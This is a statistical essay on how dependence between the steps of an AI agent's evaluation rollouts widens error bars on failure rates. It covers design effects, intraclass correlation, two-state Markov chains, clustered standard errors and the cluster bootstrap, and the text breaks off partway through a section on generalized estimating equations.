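# Serial dependence in AI evaluation rollouts and the precision of failure-rate estimates

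## How repeated failures within a rollout widen the error of a failure rate

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system an input, let it respond or act, and grade the result. In older evaluations of language models, they mostly graded one answer to one question. Many current evaluations test an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line in a loop, choosing each action itself until the task ends. A run can contain dozens or hundreds of actions, and evaluators can grade every one. The natural way to summarize failures, such as destructive commands or fabricated results, is to divide the number of failed actions by the total number of actions. Evaluators report this failure rate with an error bar to show how far chance could have moved it.

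The standard formula for the error bar on a failure rate assumes that actions are independent, like tosses of the same coin. Actions within one run seldom are. An agent that misreads an error message may build on the misreading for the next ten actions, and a run that starts in a badly configured environment may go wrong throughout. Statisticians call this serial dependence, meaning that outcomes in a sequence are related to the ones around them. When failures make further failures more likely, a thousand graded actions contain less information about the failure rate than a thousand independent ones would, so the standard error bar is too narrow.

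### What an evaluation log contains

The data come from logs, which usually contain the prompts and user messages, the model's replies and tool calls, the tool outputs, metadata such as timestamps and token counts, and often a pass-or-fail score (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*).

A log records tasks, the rollouts of each task, and the steps or turns within each rollout. A task is one problem with defined criteria for success. A rollout is one complete run of an AI agent on a task, or one complete conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt at a task a "trial" and the record of it a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory". A model's behaviour varies between runs, so evaluators often repeat each task. For example, Dubois and colleagues ran the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark ten times each, which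 made 400 rollouts. The scored unit is a step, meaning one action, in an agent rollout and a turn in a conversation.

A step's score can come from a simple rule, a human annotator or another language model, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. What counts as a failure depends on the evaluation. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent rollouts and counted a step as an error only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to a decision, not just look something up; the decision had to be wrong given the evidence available at the time; and it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

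Rollouts are long enough for the relation between steps to matter. Those of Rahman and colleagues averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on terminal tasks, with some reaching 200. Those in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 29.3 steps on simulated airline and retail service and 119.7 on harder software work. The running example here is an evaluation with 100 rollouts of 50 steps each, a realistic size given these lengths, in which 200 of the 5,000 steps are failures.

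The per-step failure rate, the share of all steps that are failures, is then 4%. The per-rollout failure rate, the share of rollouts that contain at least one failure, could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. It is 100% if every rollout has exactly two failures, and 4% if four rollouts fail at all 50 steps and the other 96 have no failures. Both records contain 200 failures in 5,000 steps, but most people would feel that they had learned much less about the agent's general failure rate from the second, because its total depends on how many rollouts happened to fail at every step. The mathematics below quantifies this difference.

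### The error bar for independent steps

A Bernoulli trial is a random event with two outcomes, coded 1 and 0, where 1 occurs with a fixed probability x. Its mean is x, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is x(1 − x). The simplest model of an evaluation treats each step as an independent Bernoulli trial with the same x, where 1 means failure. The observed failure rate is then an estimate of x.

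How good an estimate it is depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation the estimate would have if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. For n independent pass-or-fail outcomes with observed rate s, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the familiar formula:

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The "95%" describes the procedure, which should produce an interval containing the true value in about 95% of repeated samples (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). The percentage of samples in which the interval actually contains the true value is called its coverage.

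In the running example, s(1 − s) is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Dividing by 5,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.277 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 0.54 points. The evaluators would report a failure rate of 4%, with an interval from 3.46% to 4.54%. If releasing the agent required a rate below 5%, it would seem to pass comfortably, since even the upper end of the interval is below 5%.

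This textbook interval, called the Wald interval, can be unreliable even when the outcomes are independent. It relies on the estimate following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the sample is small and the rate is close to 0 or 1. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 observations and high success rates, coverage often fell below 90% and sometimes to 60% or lower. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, performs much better. The two intervals are nearly the same with 5,000 independent steps, but the difference matters once dependence has reduced the amount of information in those steps.

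### The variance of a mean when outcomes are related

Suppose the outcomes of the n steps, Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ, each have the same overall chance x of being a failure but need not be independent. The estimated failure rate is their mean, and its expected value is x, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are related. Dependence by itself therefore does not bias the estimate. Muia and Longla (2024), in *A Point on Discrete Versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains*, likewise note that the observed proportion is an unbiased estimate for the dependent sequences they study.

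The spread around x is another matter. The variance of a sum contains a term for every single outcome and a further term for every pair:

Var(mean) = (1/n²) × ( sum of all Var(Yᵢ) + 2 × sum over all pairs of Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) )

The covariance, Cov, of two outcomes is the average product of their deviations from x. It is positive if failures tend to occur together, zero if the outcomes are independent, and negative if a failure in one tends to go with a success in the other. Dividing the covariance by x(1 − x) turns it into a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

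If the steps are independent, the pair terms are zero and the n variances add up to n × x(1 − x). Dividing by n² gives x(1 − x)/n, the square of the standard error above. Positive correlations make the pair terms add to the variance. A rollout of 50 steps has 50 single terms but 1,225 pairs, so even a weak correlation across all pairs can add more to the variance than the single terms do. Negative correlations reduce the variance, so the estimate is more precise than the textbook formula implies.

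The design effect, named by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an estimated rate. Dependence therefore multiplies the standard error and the width of the confidence interval by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent outcomes that would have the same variance.

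For rollouts of m steps each, where the correlation depends only on how far apart two steps are, the pair terms collapse into a short sum. Let ρₖ be the correlation between two steps of the same rollout that lie k steps apart. A rollout has m − k such pairs, and so

design effect = 1 + (2/m) × sum over k from 1 to m − 1 of (m − k) × ρₖ

The formula assumes that different rollouts are independent of each other. Each rollout is then a cluster, a group of outcomes that may depend on each other but not on those of other groups. But ten rollouts of the same hard task may resemble one another, in which case evaluators who want to generalise to new tasks would have to treat the whole task as the cluster. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, estimate the covariance terms from the data without assuming any particular pattern in ρₖ. Assuming a pattern, however,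 helps show what determines the size of the design effect. Two simple patterns correspond to two different explanations of why failures occur close together.

### When a whole rollout shares a failure rate

The first explanation is that some rollouts are worse than others. The task may be harder, the environment may lack a tool, or the agent may have settled on a poor plan early. Such lasting differences between rollouts or tasks are called heterogeneity. In the simplest model, each rollout has its own failure rate p, drawn at random from a distribution with mean x, and its steps fail independently at that rate, so no failure affects a later one.

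The steps of a rollout are nonetheless correlated if one looks across the whole evaluation, since a failure at step 3 is a sign of a bad rollout and hence of more failures at step 40. The covariance takes one line to derive. Two steps of the same rollout both fail with probability p², which averages to x² + Var(p) over all rollouts. Subtracting x², the value under independence, leaves Var(p). Dividing by x(1 − x) gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), the correlation between any two outcomes of the same group:

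ICC = Var(p) / ( x(1 − x) )

Because p stays the same from start to end, distance makes no difference: ρₖ equals the ICC for neighbours and for steps at opposite ends of the rollout. The sum then simplifies to the formula that survey statisticians use:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Even an ICC of 0.2 gives a 50-step rollout a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 5,000 steps in the running example then provide as much information about the failure rate as 463 independent steps, and the half-width of the interval grows from 0.54 to 1.79 percentage points. The interval now runs from 2.21% to 5.79%, so the evaluators can no longer rule out a rate above 5%.

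An ICC of 0.2 is somewhat less modest than it looks. At an average failure rate of 4%, it requires the rollouts' own failure rates to have a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points, more than twice the average. Because a rate cannot go below zero, the distribution must be very lopsided, with most rollouts almost never failing and a few failing often. Anglin's simulation of classifier accuracy, in which texts correspond to steps and their authors to rollouts, shows a milder case. Anglin drew the classifier's accuracy for each author from a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. This gives an ICC of about 0.1.

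The same arithmetic applies wherever graded items fall into groups of related items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to attack prompts, which testers tend to write from a limited stock of templates and paraphrases. It cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. For one of those four, the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses. This is a real example of the lopsided distribution just described, with one prompt's success rate near one half and hundreds of others near zero.

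A shared failure rate also limits how much information one rollout can provide, however long it is. The effective size of a rollout with m steps is m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC), which approaches 1/ICC as m grows. At an ICC of 0.2, a rollout of 50 steps is worth 4.6 independent steps, and no rollout is worth more than five. This is because a very long rollout measures its own p almost exactly but is still only one draw from the distribution of p.

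Repeated ratings of the same item can provide little more information than a single rating. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item of a benchmark ten times. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. These figures should not be used to estimate the ICC of agent steps, because ten verdicts on one unchanged item are much closer to being copies of each other than 50 successive actions of an agent.

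### When one failure makes the next more likely

In the other explanation, all rollouts start out equally good, but a failure changes what follows. For example, the agent deletes a file it needs later or treats its own wrong conclusion as fact. Carry-over is a change in the chance of failure caused by an earlier failure in the same rollout. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) points to this mechanism in conversations, where the model conditions each reply on everything said before and the user's next message responds to that reply. Ordinary software can also produce runs of failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes programs that fail on certain regions of their possible inputs. If successive inputs pass through such a region, the program fails several times in a row.

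The simplest model of this is a two-state Markov chain, a sequence in which the chance of the next outcome depends only on the present one. Salako and Zhao use a version due to the statistician Jerome Klotz, which has two parameters. One is the overall failure rate x. The other, written L here, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. (Salako and Zhao write it as the Greek letter lambda.) For the failure rate to stay at x from step to step, the probability of a failure after a success has to be

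x(1 − L) / (1 − x)

If L equals x, the steps are independent. If L is larger than x, failures cluster, and if L is smaller, failures and successes alternate more often than they would by chance. When L = 1, the chain never changes state, so a rollout fails at every step or at none.

The lag-1 autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between an outcome and the one just before it in the same rollout. Two successive steps both fail with probability xL. Subtracting x² gives the covariance x(L − x), and dividing by x(1 − x) gives

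r = (L − x) / (1 − x)

This is also the difference between the chance of failure after a failure and the chance after a success, which makes it easy to read off a log. Muia and Longla show that the influence of a step fades geometrically: outcomes k steps apart have correlation r multiplied by itself k times, rᵏ. With r = 0.6 the correlation is 0.6 for neighbours, 0.36 at two steps, 0.08 at five and 0.006 at ten. Putting rᵏ into the sum for the design effect and adding up the geometric series, as they do, yields an exact expression for a rollout of m steps:

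design effect = (1 + r)/(1 − r) − 2r(1 − rᵐ) / ( m(1 − r)² )

The last term shrinks as the rollout gets longer, so the design effect approaches (1 + r)/(1 − r). The term matters for short rollouts, where many of the steps that a given step could have influenced would come after the rollout ends. With r = 0.6, the limit is 4. The design effect is 4 − 0.15 = 3.85 for rollouts of 50 steps and about 3.25 for rollouts of 10 steps.

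In the running example, r = 0.6 means that a step fails 61.6% of the time after a failure and 1.6% of the time after a success. The effective sample size is 5,000 / 3.85, or about 1,300 steps, and the half-width of the interval is 1.07 percentage points. The interval, from 2.93% to 5.07%, narrowly includes the 5% line.

Real agents are close to this. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use (the terminal tasks), the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. If we model the steps as two-state chains, r is about 0.37 for software engineering and 0.53 for computer use. For rollouts of their average lengths, 28 and 33 steps, the design effects would be roughly 2.1 and 3.1, so error bars that treated the steps as independent should have been about 1.5 and 1.8 times as wide. These design effects are probably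 underestimates, because the percentages pool rollouts of different quality. Mixing good and bad rollouts raises the chance of a failure after a failure even if failures don't carry over from one step to the next. If part of the measured r comes from this mixing, the correlation does not fade with distance as it would in a two-state chain, and the true design effect is larger.

Dependence can also be negative, since an agent that gets an error message might take special care over its next step. Schessl found mean lag-1 autocorrelations from −0.393 to 0.922 among 66 numerical measures of conversation turns, though these measures describe text rather than failures. The lowest was for a measure of the change from one turn to the next, where a jump up tends to precede a jump down. When failures are rare, negative dependence in the chain can improve precision only slightly, whereas positive dependence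 can reduce it a good deal. Even if a failure never followed a failure (L = 0), the design effect for long rollouts would only fall to 1 − 2x. At a failure rate of 4% that is 0.92, and the half-width would drop from 0.54 to 0.52 points.

### One count, three error bars

The table shows what the same 200 failures in 5,000 steps imply under each assumption. The last column gives the expected share of rollouts with no failures. For the shared rate, this share is calculated assuming that rates vary across rollouts according to a beta distribution.

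| Steps within a rollout | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width of 95% interval | Rollouts with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 5,000 | 0.54 points | 13% |
| Two-state chain, r = 0.6 | 3.85 | about 1,300 | 1.07 points | 44% |
| Shared rate, ICC = 0.2 | 10.8 | about 460 | 1.79 points | 64% |

An evaluator who always reports ±0.54 points will be overconfident. By the bell-curve approximation, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true failure rate in about 68% of repeated evaluations if the chain model is correct, and in about 45% if the shared-rate model is correct. The evaluator can't detect this from the pooled count, but the last column suggests that they might from the ungrouped log. If steps were independent, 87 of 100 rollouts should contain at least one failure, so a log in which only 40 do would be hard to reconcile with independence.

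Adding rollouts narrows the error under both kinds of dependence, but lengthening them helps much only if the dependence fades. Suppose the evaluators can run another 5,000 steps. Doubling the length of each rollout to 100 steps reduces the half-width from 1.07 to 0.76 points under the chain, nearly the same proportional drop as with independent steps, but only from 1.79 to 1.75 under the shared rate. Running 100 additional rollouts of 50 steps instead reduces it to 0.75 points under the chain and 1.26 under the shared rate.

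The lag-1 autocorrelation doesn't determine the size of the error bar, because the variance also depends on the correlation between steps further apart. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect at 50 steps is about 1.5 when the correlation fades with distance, as in the chain, and 10.8 when it stays at 0.2 throughout the rollout. The correlation between distant steps is small in each pair and easy to miss, but a 50-step rollout has more than a thousand pairs of non-neighbouring steps, and each contributes to the variance. Real logs may well contain both patterns, and a mixed model with latent autoregressive errors is one way to account for both.

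The effective sample size matches only the variance of the dependent data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore treats putting it into formulas for independent trials as a first-order heuristic, and prefers to model the varying rates directly. The substitution is weakest when a log contains no failures, but it can also go wrong when there are many. Muia and Longla simulated chains of 500 outcomes with a failure rate of 10% and a 90% chance that a failure follows a failure, and computed intervals that took the dependence into account. The intervals contained the true rate only 83.5% of the time, and 88% with 1,000 outcomes. The design effect of such a chain is about 17, so 500 outcomes are worth about 29 independent ones, with about three failures among them. With so few, the bell curve is again a poor approximation to the distribution of the estimate. In the running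 example with a shared rate, where the effective sample size is 463, replacing the Wald interval with a Wilson interval moves the range from 2.2–5.8% to 2.6–6.2%, a shift that would have been negligible with 5,000 independent steps.

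## The case for treating steps as independent trials

Pooling an agent's steps can be valid even though the steps depend on each other, because the textbook error bar requires only that the failures be independent. Each command responds to the output of the one before, and an edit at step 30 may make sense only because of a file the agent opened at step 12. The failures may still be independent. Similarly, when a copyist types out a novel, every word depends on the sentence around it, but the typing errors may fall at random, at the same rate on every page.

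The exact condition is that every step has the same probability p of failing, whatever happened earlier in the rollout. The outcomes are then independent, no matter what the agent is doing. To prove this, let yᵢ be 1 if step i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be the number of failures in n steps.

P(step i fails | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = p, because this is an average over all histories with those outcomes, and the chance is p in every one of them

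P(y₁, …, yₙ) = product over i of P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = p^F × (1 − p)^(n − F)

The second line is the probability of the same record from n tosses of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability p.

Whether steps can be treated as independent trials depends partly on how evaluators score them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of 100 words. Each turn supplied one or more words, and the model had to add their values to a running total. If graders marked every incorrect total as a failure, one mistake would cause nearly all later turns to be marked as failures too. Sinha and colleagues instead counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. This removes the most mechanical kind of carry-over between turns, and evaluators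 of agents can do much the same by judging each action on the evidence available at the time.

Even with careful scoring, the condition is hard to meet, because the chance of failure must be p in every rollout, after a failure as well as after a success. The agents studied by Rahman and colleagues don't meet it, since they erred far more often after a wrong step than after a correct one. Models that reason before answering may come closer, since Sinha and colleagues found in error-injection experiments that earlier mistakes did not make such models less accurate.

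### Errors that compound

The best-known use of the assumption is an argument against language models that the computer scientist Yann LeCun began making in talks in 2023. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

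P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun's slide does not mention independence. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that it was a strong assumption.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the per-token error rate e is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. Under the formula, the chance of a correct answer falls to 50% at about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and at about 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a two-state chain in which a model that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering, for instance because a proof checker rejects an invalid step and the model tries again.

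Sinha and colleagues draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Their Proposition 1 solves it for length. If p now stands for the chance that a step is correct, a model completes H steps without error with probability pᴴ, so the length at which its success rate has fallen to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model's accuracy is constant, its steps are independent and it never corrects its own errors, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task at 99% accuracy per step and a 693-step task at 99.9%. A gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes these assumptions only to illustrate this effect, and its own data contradict them. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model tested without reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50%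 within 15 turns.

Neither use of the formula supports pooling much. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ holds as long as the chance of error is constant until the first error, whatever happens afterward. The philosopher Toby Ord's constant-hazard model of AI agents makes the same assumption. If an error really were unrecoverable, and graders marked every later token as wrong, the outcomes would be about as dependent as they could be.

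When failures cluster, assuming independence makes the error bar on the failure rate too narrow and forecasts of error-free runs too pessimistic. In the running example, the two-state chain implies more than three times as many failure-free rollouts as independence does. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) warn of both errors in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency.

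### Whether an agent resets between steps

Engineers who test safety-critical software usually justify treating demands as independent on the grounds that the system resets between them. Salako and Zhao describe the typical case as a system that rarely has to act and that returns, along with its surroundings, to the same state between demands. Some protection systems in nuclear power plants work this way. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain that such a system starts from a fixed state, reads the plant's measurements over a short period, acts if necessary and then returns to its starting state. A failure on one demand leaves nothing behind that could cause a failure on the next.

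By their strict standard for "nothing", even a reboot is not a full reset, because the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator.

An agent that reads its own history is not reset between steps in this sense, although it comes close. A model's weights don't normally change during a rollout, and in a simple agent the only thing carried from one call to the next is text that the model receives again as input. Ladkin and Littlewood allow for software that uses memory in a harmless way. For example, a controller that reacts when a temperature rises too fast has to store earlier readings, but they split it into a part that calculates the rate of rise and a part that responds to that rate without using memory. However, successive inputs must also be independent, and an agent's usually are not. The input at step 31 is usually the input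 at step 30 with some text added, so it still contains any false conclusion that was in the earlier input.

For software that works in cycles, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything the program receives between two resets as a single input. The equivalent for an agent is the whole rollout, provided the evaluators restore files, databases and accounts before each one. So the reset argument is a good reason to treat rollouts, but not steps, as independent.

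Strigini and Littlewood list several ways dependence arises without a reset. For example, the first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or the computer may be overloaded. Possible counterparts in an agent rollout include a damaged working directory and an overfull context. Software engineers have often assumed independence anyway. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, complained that much of the literature did not seriously address dependence, even though the independence assumption could easily fail in practice.

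Evaluators can sometimes keep the independence assumption by changing what they count. Strigini and Littlewood suggest treating a burst of failures as one event. In the running example with a two-state chain, the 200 failures would form about 80 bursts. The chance that a new burst begins after a success is always 1.6%, so the steps that follow a success can be treated as independent trials. Whether bursts are the right thing to count depends on the harm. If a spacecraft loses one photograph with every failure, its operators care about the total number of failures, but if the first failure destroys the craft, only the start of the first burst matters. Counting bursts also doesn't remove the dependence when some rollouts are more prone to failure throughout, because those rollouts will have more bursts too.

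### Independence given step type, position and task

A weaker claim than plain independence is that failures are independent after accounting for covariates, the recorded features of each step. Each step has a failure probability pᵢ that depends on covariates such as the type of action, its position in the rollout and the task. Under this claim, failures can still cluster in the log. For example, if an agent reads first and writes last, and writing is harder, failures will be concentrated near the end even though none of them causes another.

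Variation of this kind doesn't necessarily widen the error bar. If every rollout of m steps has the same sequence of easy and hard steps, with an average failure rate of x, the number of failures in a rollout has variance

m × x(1 − x) − sum over i of (pᵢ − x)²

which is smaller than the textbook value. For example, a rollout with 20 steps at 1% and five at 16% averages 4%, but its failure count has a variance of 0.87, compared with 0.96 for 25 steps at 4% each. A decline in accuracy over the course of a rollout, like the one Sinha and colleagues observed, would therefore make the pooled error bar slightly too wide if it were the same in every rollout and nothing else were going on.

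The error widens because of differences between rollouts. Suppose the 100 rollouts in the running example are on 100 different tasks, half with a failure rate of 2% and half with 6%. If the evaluators want the failure rate for new tasks from the same source, the ICC is about 0.01, the design effect is 1.5 and the half-width is 0.67 points. If they only want the rate on these 100 tasks, they can include the task as a covariate, and the half-width goes back to 0.54 points. Both half-widths are correct, but most people who read a failure rate probably want to know the rate for new tasks.

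Covariates are also useful when the mix of steps will change. Strigini and Littlewood describe testing a spacecraft's software separately for launch, orbit, re-entry and landing, then averaging the failure rates, weighted by the time spent in each phase. Engineers can then calculate the rate for a mission with a different schedule without new tests, as long as the rate within each phase stays the same. Evaluators could do the same for an agent that will write files more often in deployment than in testing.

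Covariates can't account for causes that nobody recorded. Strigini and Littlewood consider missions that differ in failure rate for unknown reasons, and warn that a few long tests may all come from the same kind of mission. Some covariates can also hide dependence. Suppose an evaluator labels some steps as "debugging" and finds that failures are independent given the label. If the agent starts debugging because it has failed, and debugging steps fail often, one failure still leads to others. The number of debugging steps will vary between rollouts, and the error bar on the overall failure rate has to include that variation.

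### Comparing failure counts across rollouts

Evaluators can check for dependence with very little work. They count the failures in each rollout and see whether the counts vary more than they would if steps were independent. For independent steps, the count in a rollout of m steps has the binomial variance, m × x(1 − x). Dependence multiplies this by the design effect, so

design effect ≈ observed variance of the counts / ( m × x(1 − x) )

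The ratio allows for any pattern of dependence within a rollout but assumes that rollouts are independent of each other. Where several rollouts share a task, the evaluators may therefore have to compare totals by task instead.

If 200 rollouts of 25 steps each have a failure rate of 4% per step, they average one failure per rollout. With independent steps, the expected variance of the failure count per rollout is 25 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.96. To get the observed variance, the evaluators subtract 1 from each rollout's count, square the results, add them up and divide by 199. If this comes to 2.9, the design effect (the ratio of observed to expected variance) is about 3, and the half-width of the 95% interval should be 0.94 percentage points instead of 0.54. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since with independent steps the ratio would usually fall between about 0.75 and 1.25 in a log of this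 size.

If the excess variance comes from rollouts with different failure rates, the ICC is (3.02 − 1)/24, or about 0.08. A two-state chain with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.52 would produce the same variance ratio, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. A ratio close to 1 would be a good reason to pool steps, and pooling does little harm in some conversation logs.

The test becomes unreliable when failures are few. If the same 200 rollouts contained only four failures, all in different rollouts, the ratio would be 0.99. Moving one of those failures into the same rollout as another would raise the ratio to 1.49. With no failures, the ratio is undefined.

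Even a log with many failures can lack the rare rollouts that cause most of the dependence. Suppose that one rollout in 500 fails at all 25 steps, while steps in the other rollouts fail independently 4% of the time. The true design effect is 2.1 because the rare rollouts add so much variance. But about two-thirds of logs with 200 rollouts would contain none of them, and the design effects estimated from those logs would be close to 1.

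Differences in rollout length also distort the simple ratio, because longer rollouts tend to have more failures even when steps are independent. If half the rollouts had 5 steps and half had 45, all with independent failures at 4%, the ratio would be 1.67. The usual fix is to compare each rollout with its own expected count, by summing (count − mx)² / (m × x(1 − x)) over all rollouts and dividing by the number of rollouts minus one. This corrects the test, but the result is no longer the design effect of the pooled rate, because long rollouts contribute more steps to the pool. With an ICC of 0.084, the corrected ratio would be about 3.0 and the true design effect about 4.4. Even the corrected test assumes that length is unrelated to failure, which is doubtful for agents that stop early when they crash or carry on longer when they are stuck.

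## The case for treating the whole rollout as one observation

Evaluators can get a sound error bar without knowing how the steps of a rollout depend on each other, as long as they know which parts of the log are independent. If every rollout starts from a fresh copy of its environment, the reset argument applies to whole rollouts, and the running example contains 100 observations rather than 5,000. Each observation is one rollout's total number of failures, and the steps within that rollout can depend on each other in any way.

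Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on "the unit of randomization", meaning whatever the evaluators drew or started separately. In a reading test with several questions per passage, the unit is the passage. For an agent, it is the rollout, or the task if the evaluators drew a sample of tasks and ran each one several times. Occasionally a problem affects every rollout in a batch, such as a search tool breaking down for an afternoon, and the safest cluster is then the batch.

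The choice of unit can substantially change the width of the interval around a failure rate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model that gave harmful answers on many topics after training on a narrow set of bad advice. Judges rated 27.7% of 2,100 answers as misaligned, but the answers came from only 83 prompts, eight of which supplied more than half of them. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit and gives an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have run from 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

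### The clustered standard error

Miller's clustered standard error takes the textbook formula and adds a correction for pairs of related outcomes. Let y be 1 for a failed step and 0 for any other step, let s be the pooled failure rate, and let n be the total number of steps. Then

(clustered standard error)² = s(1 − s)/n + (1/n²) × sum over rollouts of the sum over i ≠ j of (yᵢ − s)(yⱼ − s)

Here s(1 − s)/n is the squared standard error for independent steps. The double sum adds the products of the deviations from the average for every pair of different steps in the same rollout, counting each pair in both orders. The formula has no terms for pairs in different rollouts. At a failure rate of 4%, a pair of failures contributes 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92, a failure and a success contribute −0.04, and two successes contribute 0.002. These products roughly cancel if failures are independent, but the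 large positive ones outweigh the rest if failures cluster in a few rollouts.

All the products within one rollout, including each step multiplied by itself, add up to the square of that rollout's total deviation. If F is the number of failures in a rollout of m steps, the formula therefore shrinks to

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( sum over rollouts of (F − ms)² )

Evaluators need only each rollout's length and failure count to calculate the standard error. In one version of the running example, four rollouts fail at all 50 steps and the other 96 never fail. The average is two failures per rollout, so the sum of squared deviations is 4 × 48² + 96 × 2² = 9,600, and the standard error is √9,600 / 5,000, or 1.96 percentage points. This is the same as the standard error for four failures in 100 independent trials, because each rollout fails either at every step or at none. If every rollout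 instead has exactly two failures, the formula gives zero. I would be wary of reporting a standard error of zero, but such regularity would be evidence that another 100 rollouts would also produce about 200 failures.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Anthropic's statement that clustered errors on popular evaluations can be over three times the naive ones is based on this result. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which puts each maths question in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. Squaring the ratios and assuming equal group sizes gives intraclass correlations (ICCs) of roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. The adjustment was small on RACE-H because its groups are small and the questions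 within each group are only weakly related.

Treating each rollout as one observation doesn't change the estimated failure rate, although some object that reducing 5,000 steps to 100 totals throws away data. If the steps are independent, the clustered error will usually be close to the textbook one. With 100 rollouts of 50 independent steps, the two would typically differ by about 8%. That seems a small drawback for protection against an error bar that could be three times too narrow.

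### Resampling whole rollouts

The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar interval by simulation. For a log with G rollouts, the procedure is:

1. Draw G rollouts at random from the log with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every step of each rollout drawn, and divide the total number of failures by the total number of steps.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
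4. Sort the resulting rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The program draws whole rollouts because drawing individual steps would break up the clusters and reproduce the narrow interval calculated as if steps were independent.

When four of 100 rollouts fail throughout, the bootstrap interval runs from 1% to 8%, while the clustered standard error gives 0.2% to 7.8%. The bootstrap interval is lopsided because a resample can contain many more than four bad rollouts but no fewer than zero. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or statistics. An evaluator might use it for the median number of failures per rollout or the ratio of two agents' failure rates.

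The hierarchical bootstrap is a variant of the cluster bootstrap that also resamples the steps within each rollout it draws, which adds variation and widens the intervals. In Anglin's simulations of texts grouped by author, its intervals were too wide when authors wrote about three texts each, but it was more accurate than the plain cluster bootstrap when they wrote about 30. Many agent rollouts resemble the second case. Anglin also recommends adding one imaginary author with one success and one failure, which helps when the sample is small and the rate is close to 0 or 1.

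### Generalized estimating equations

Evaluators often want more than one overall rate, and may ask how failure varies with the type of action or the position of a step. They can use generalized estimating equations, which the biostatisticians Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced in 1986, to fit a regression for the average chance of failure. The analyst supplies a working correlation, a guess at how outcomes in the same rollout are related. The usual guesses are that the outcomes are independent, that every pair has the same correlation, or that the correlation fades with the distance between steps.

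For each rollout, let y be the column of outcomes, μ the column of predicted failure chances, D the matrix of rates at which those predictions change with the regression coefficients, and V the covariance matrix that the working correlation implies. The fitted coefficients solve

sum over rollouts of Dᵀ V⁻¹ (y − μ) = 0

This chooses predictions that match the data on average, while V reduces the influence of outcomes that largely repeat each other. The robust variance of the coefficients is then

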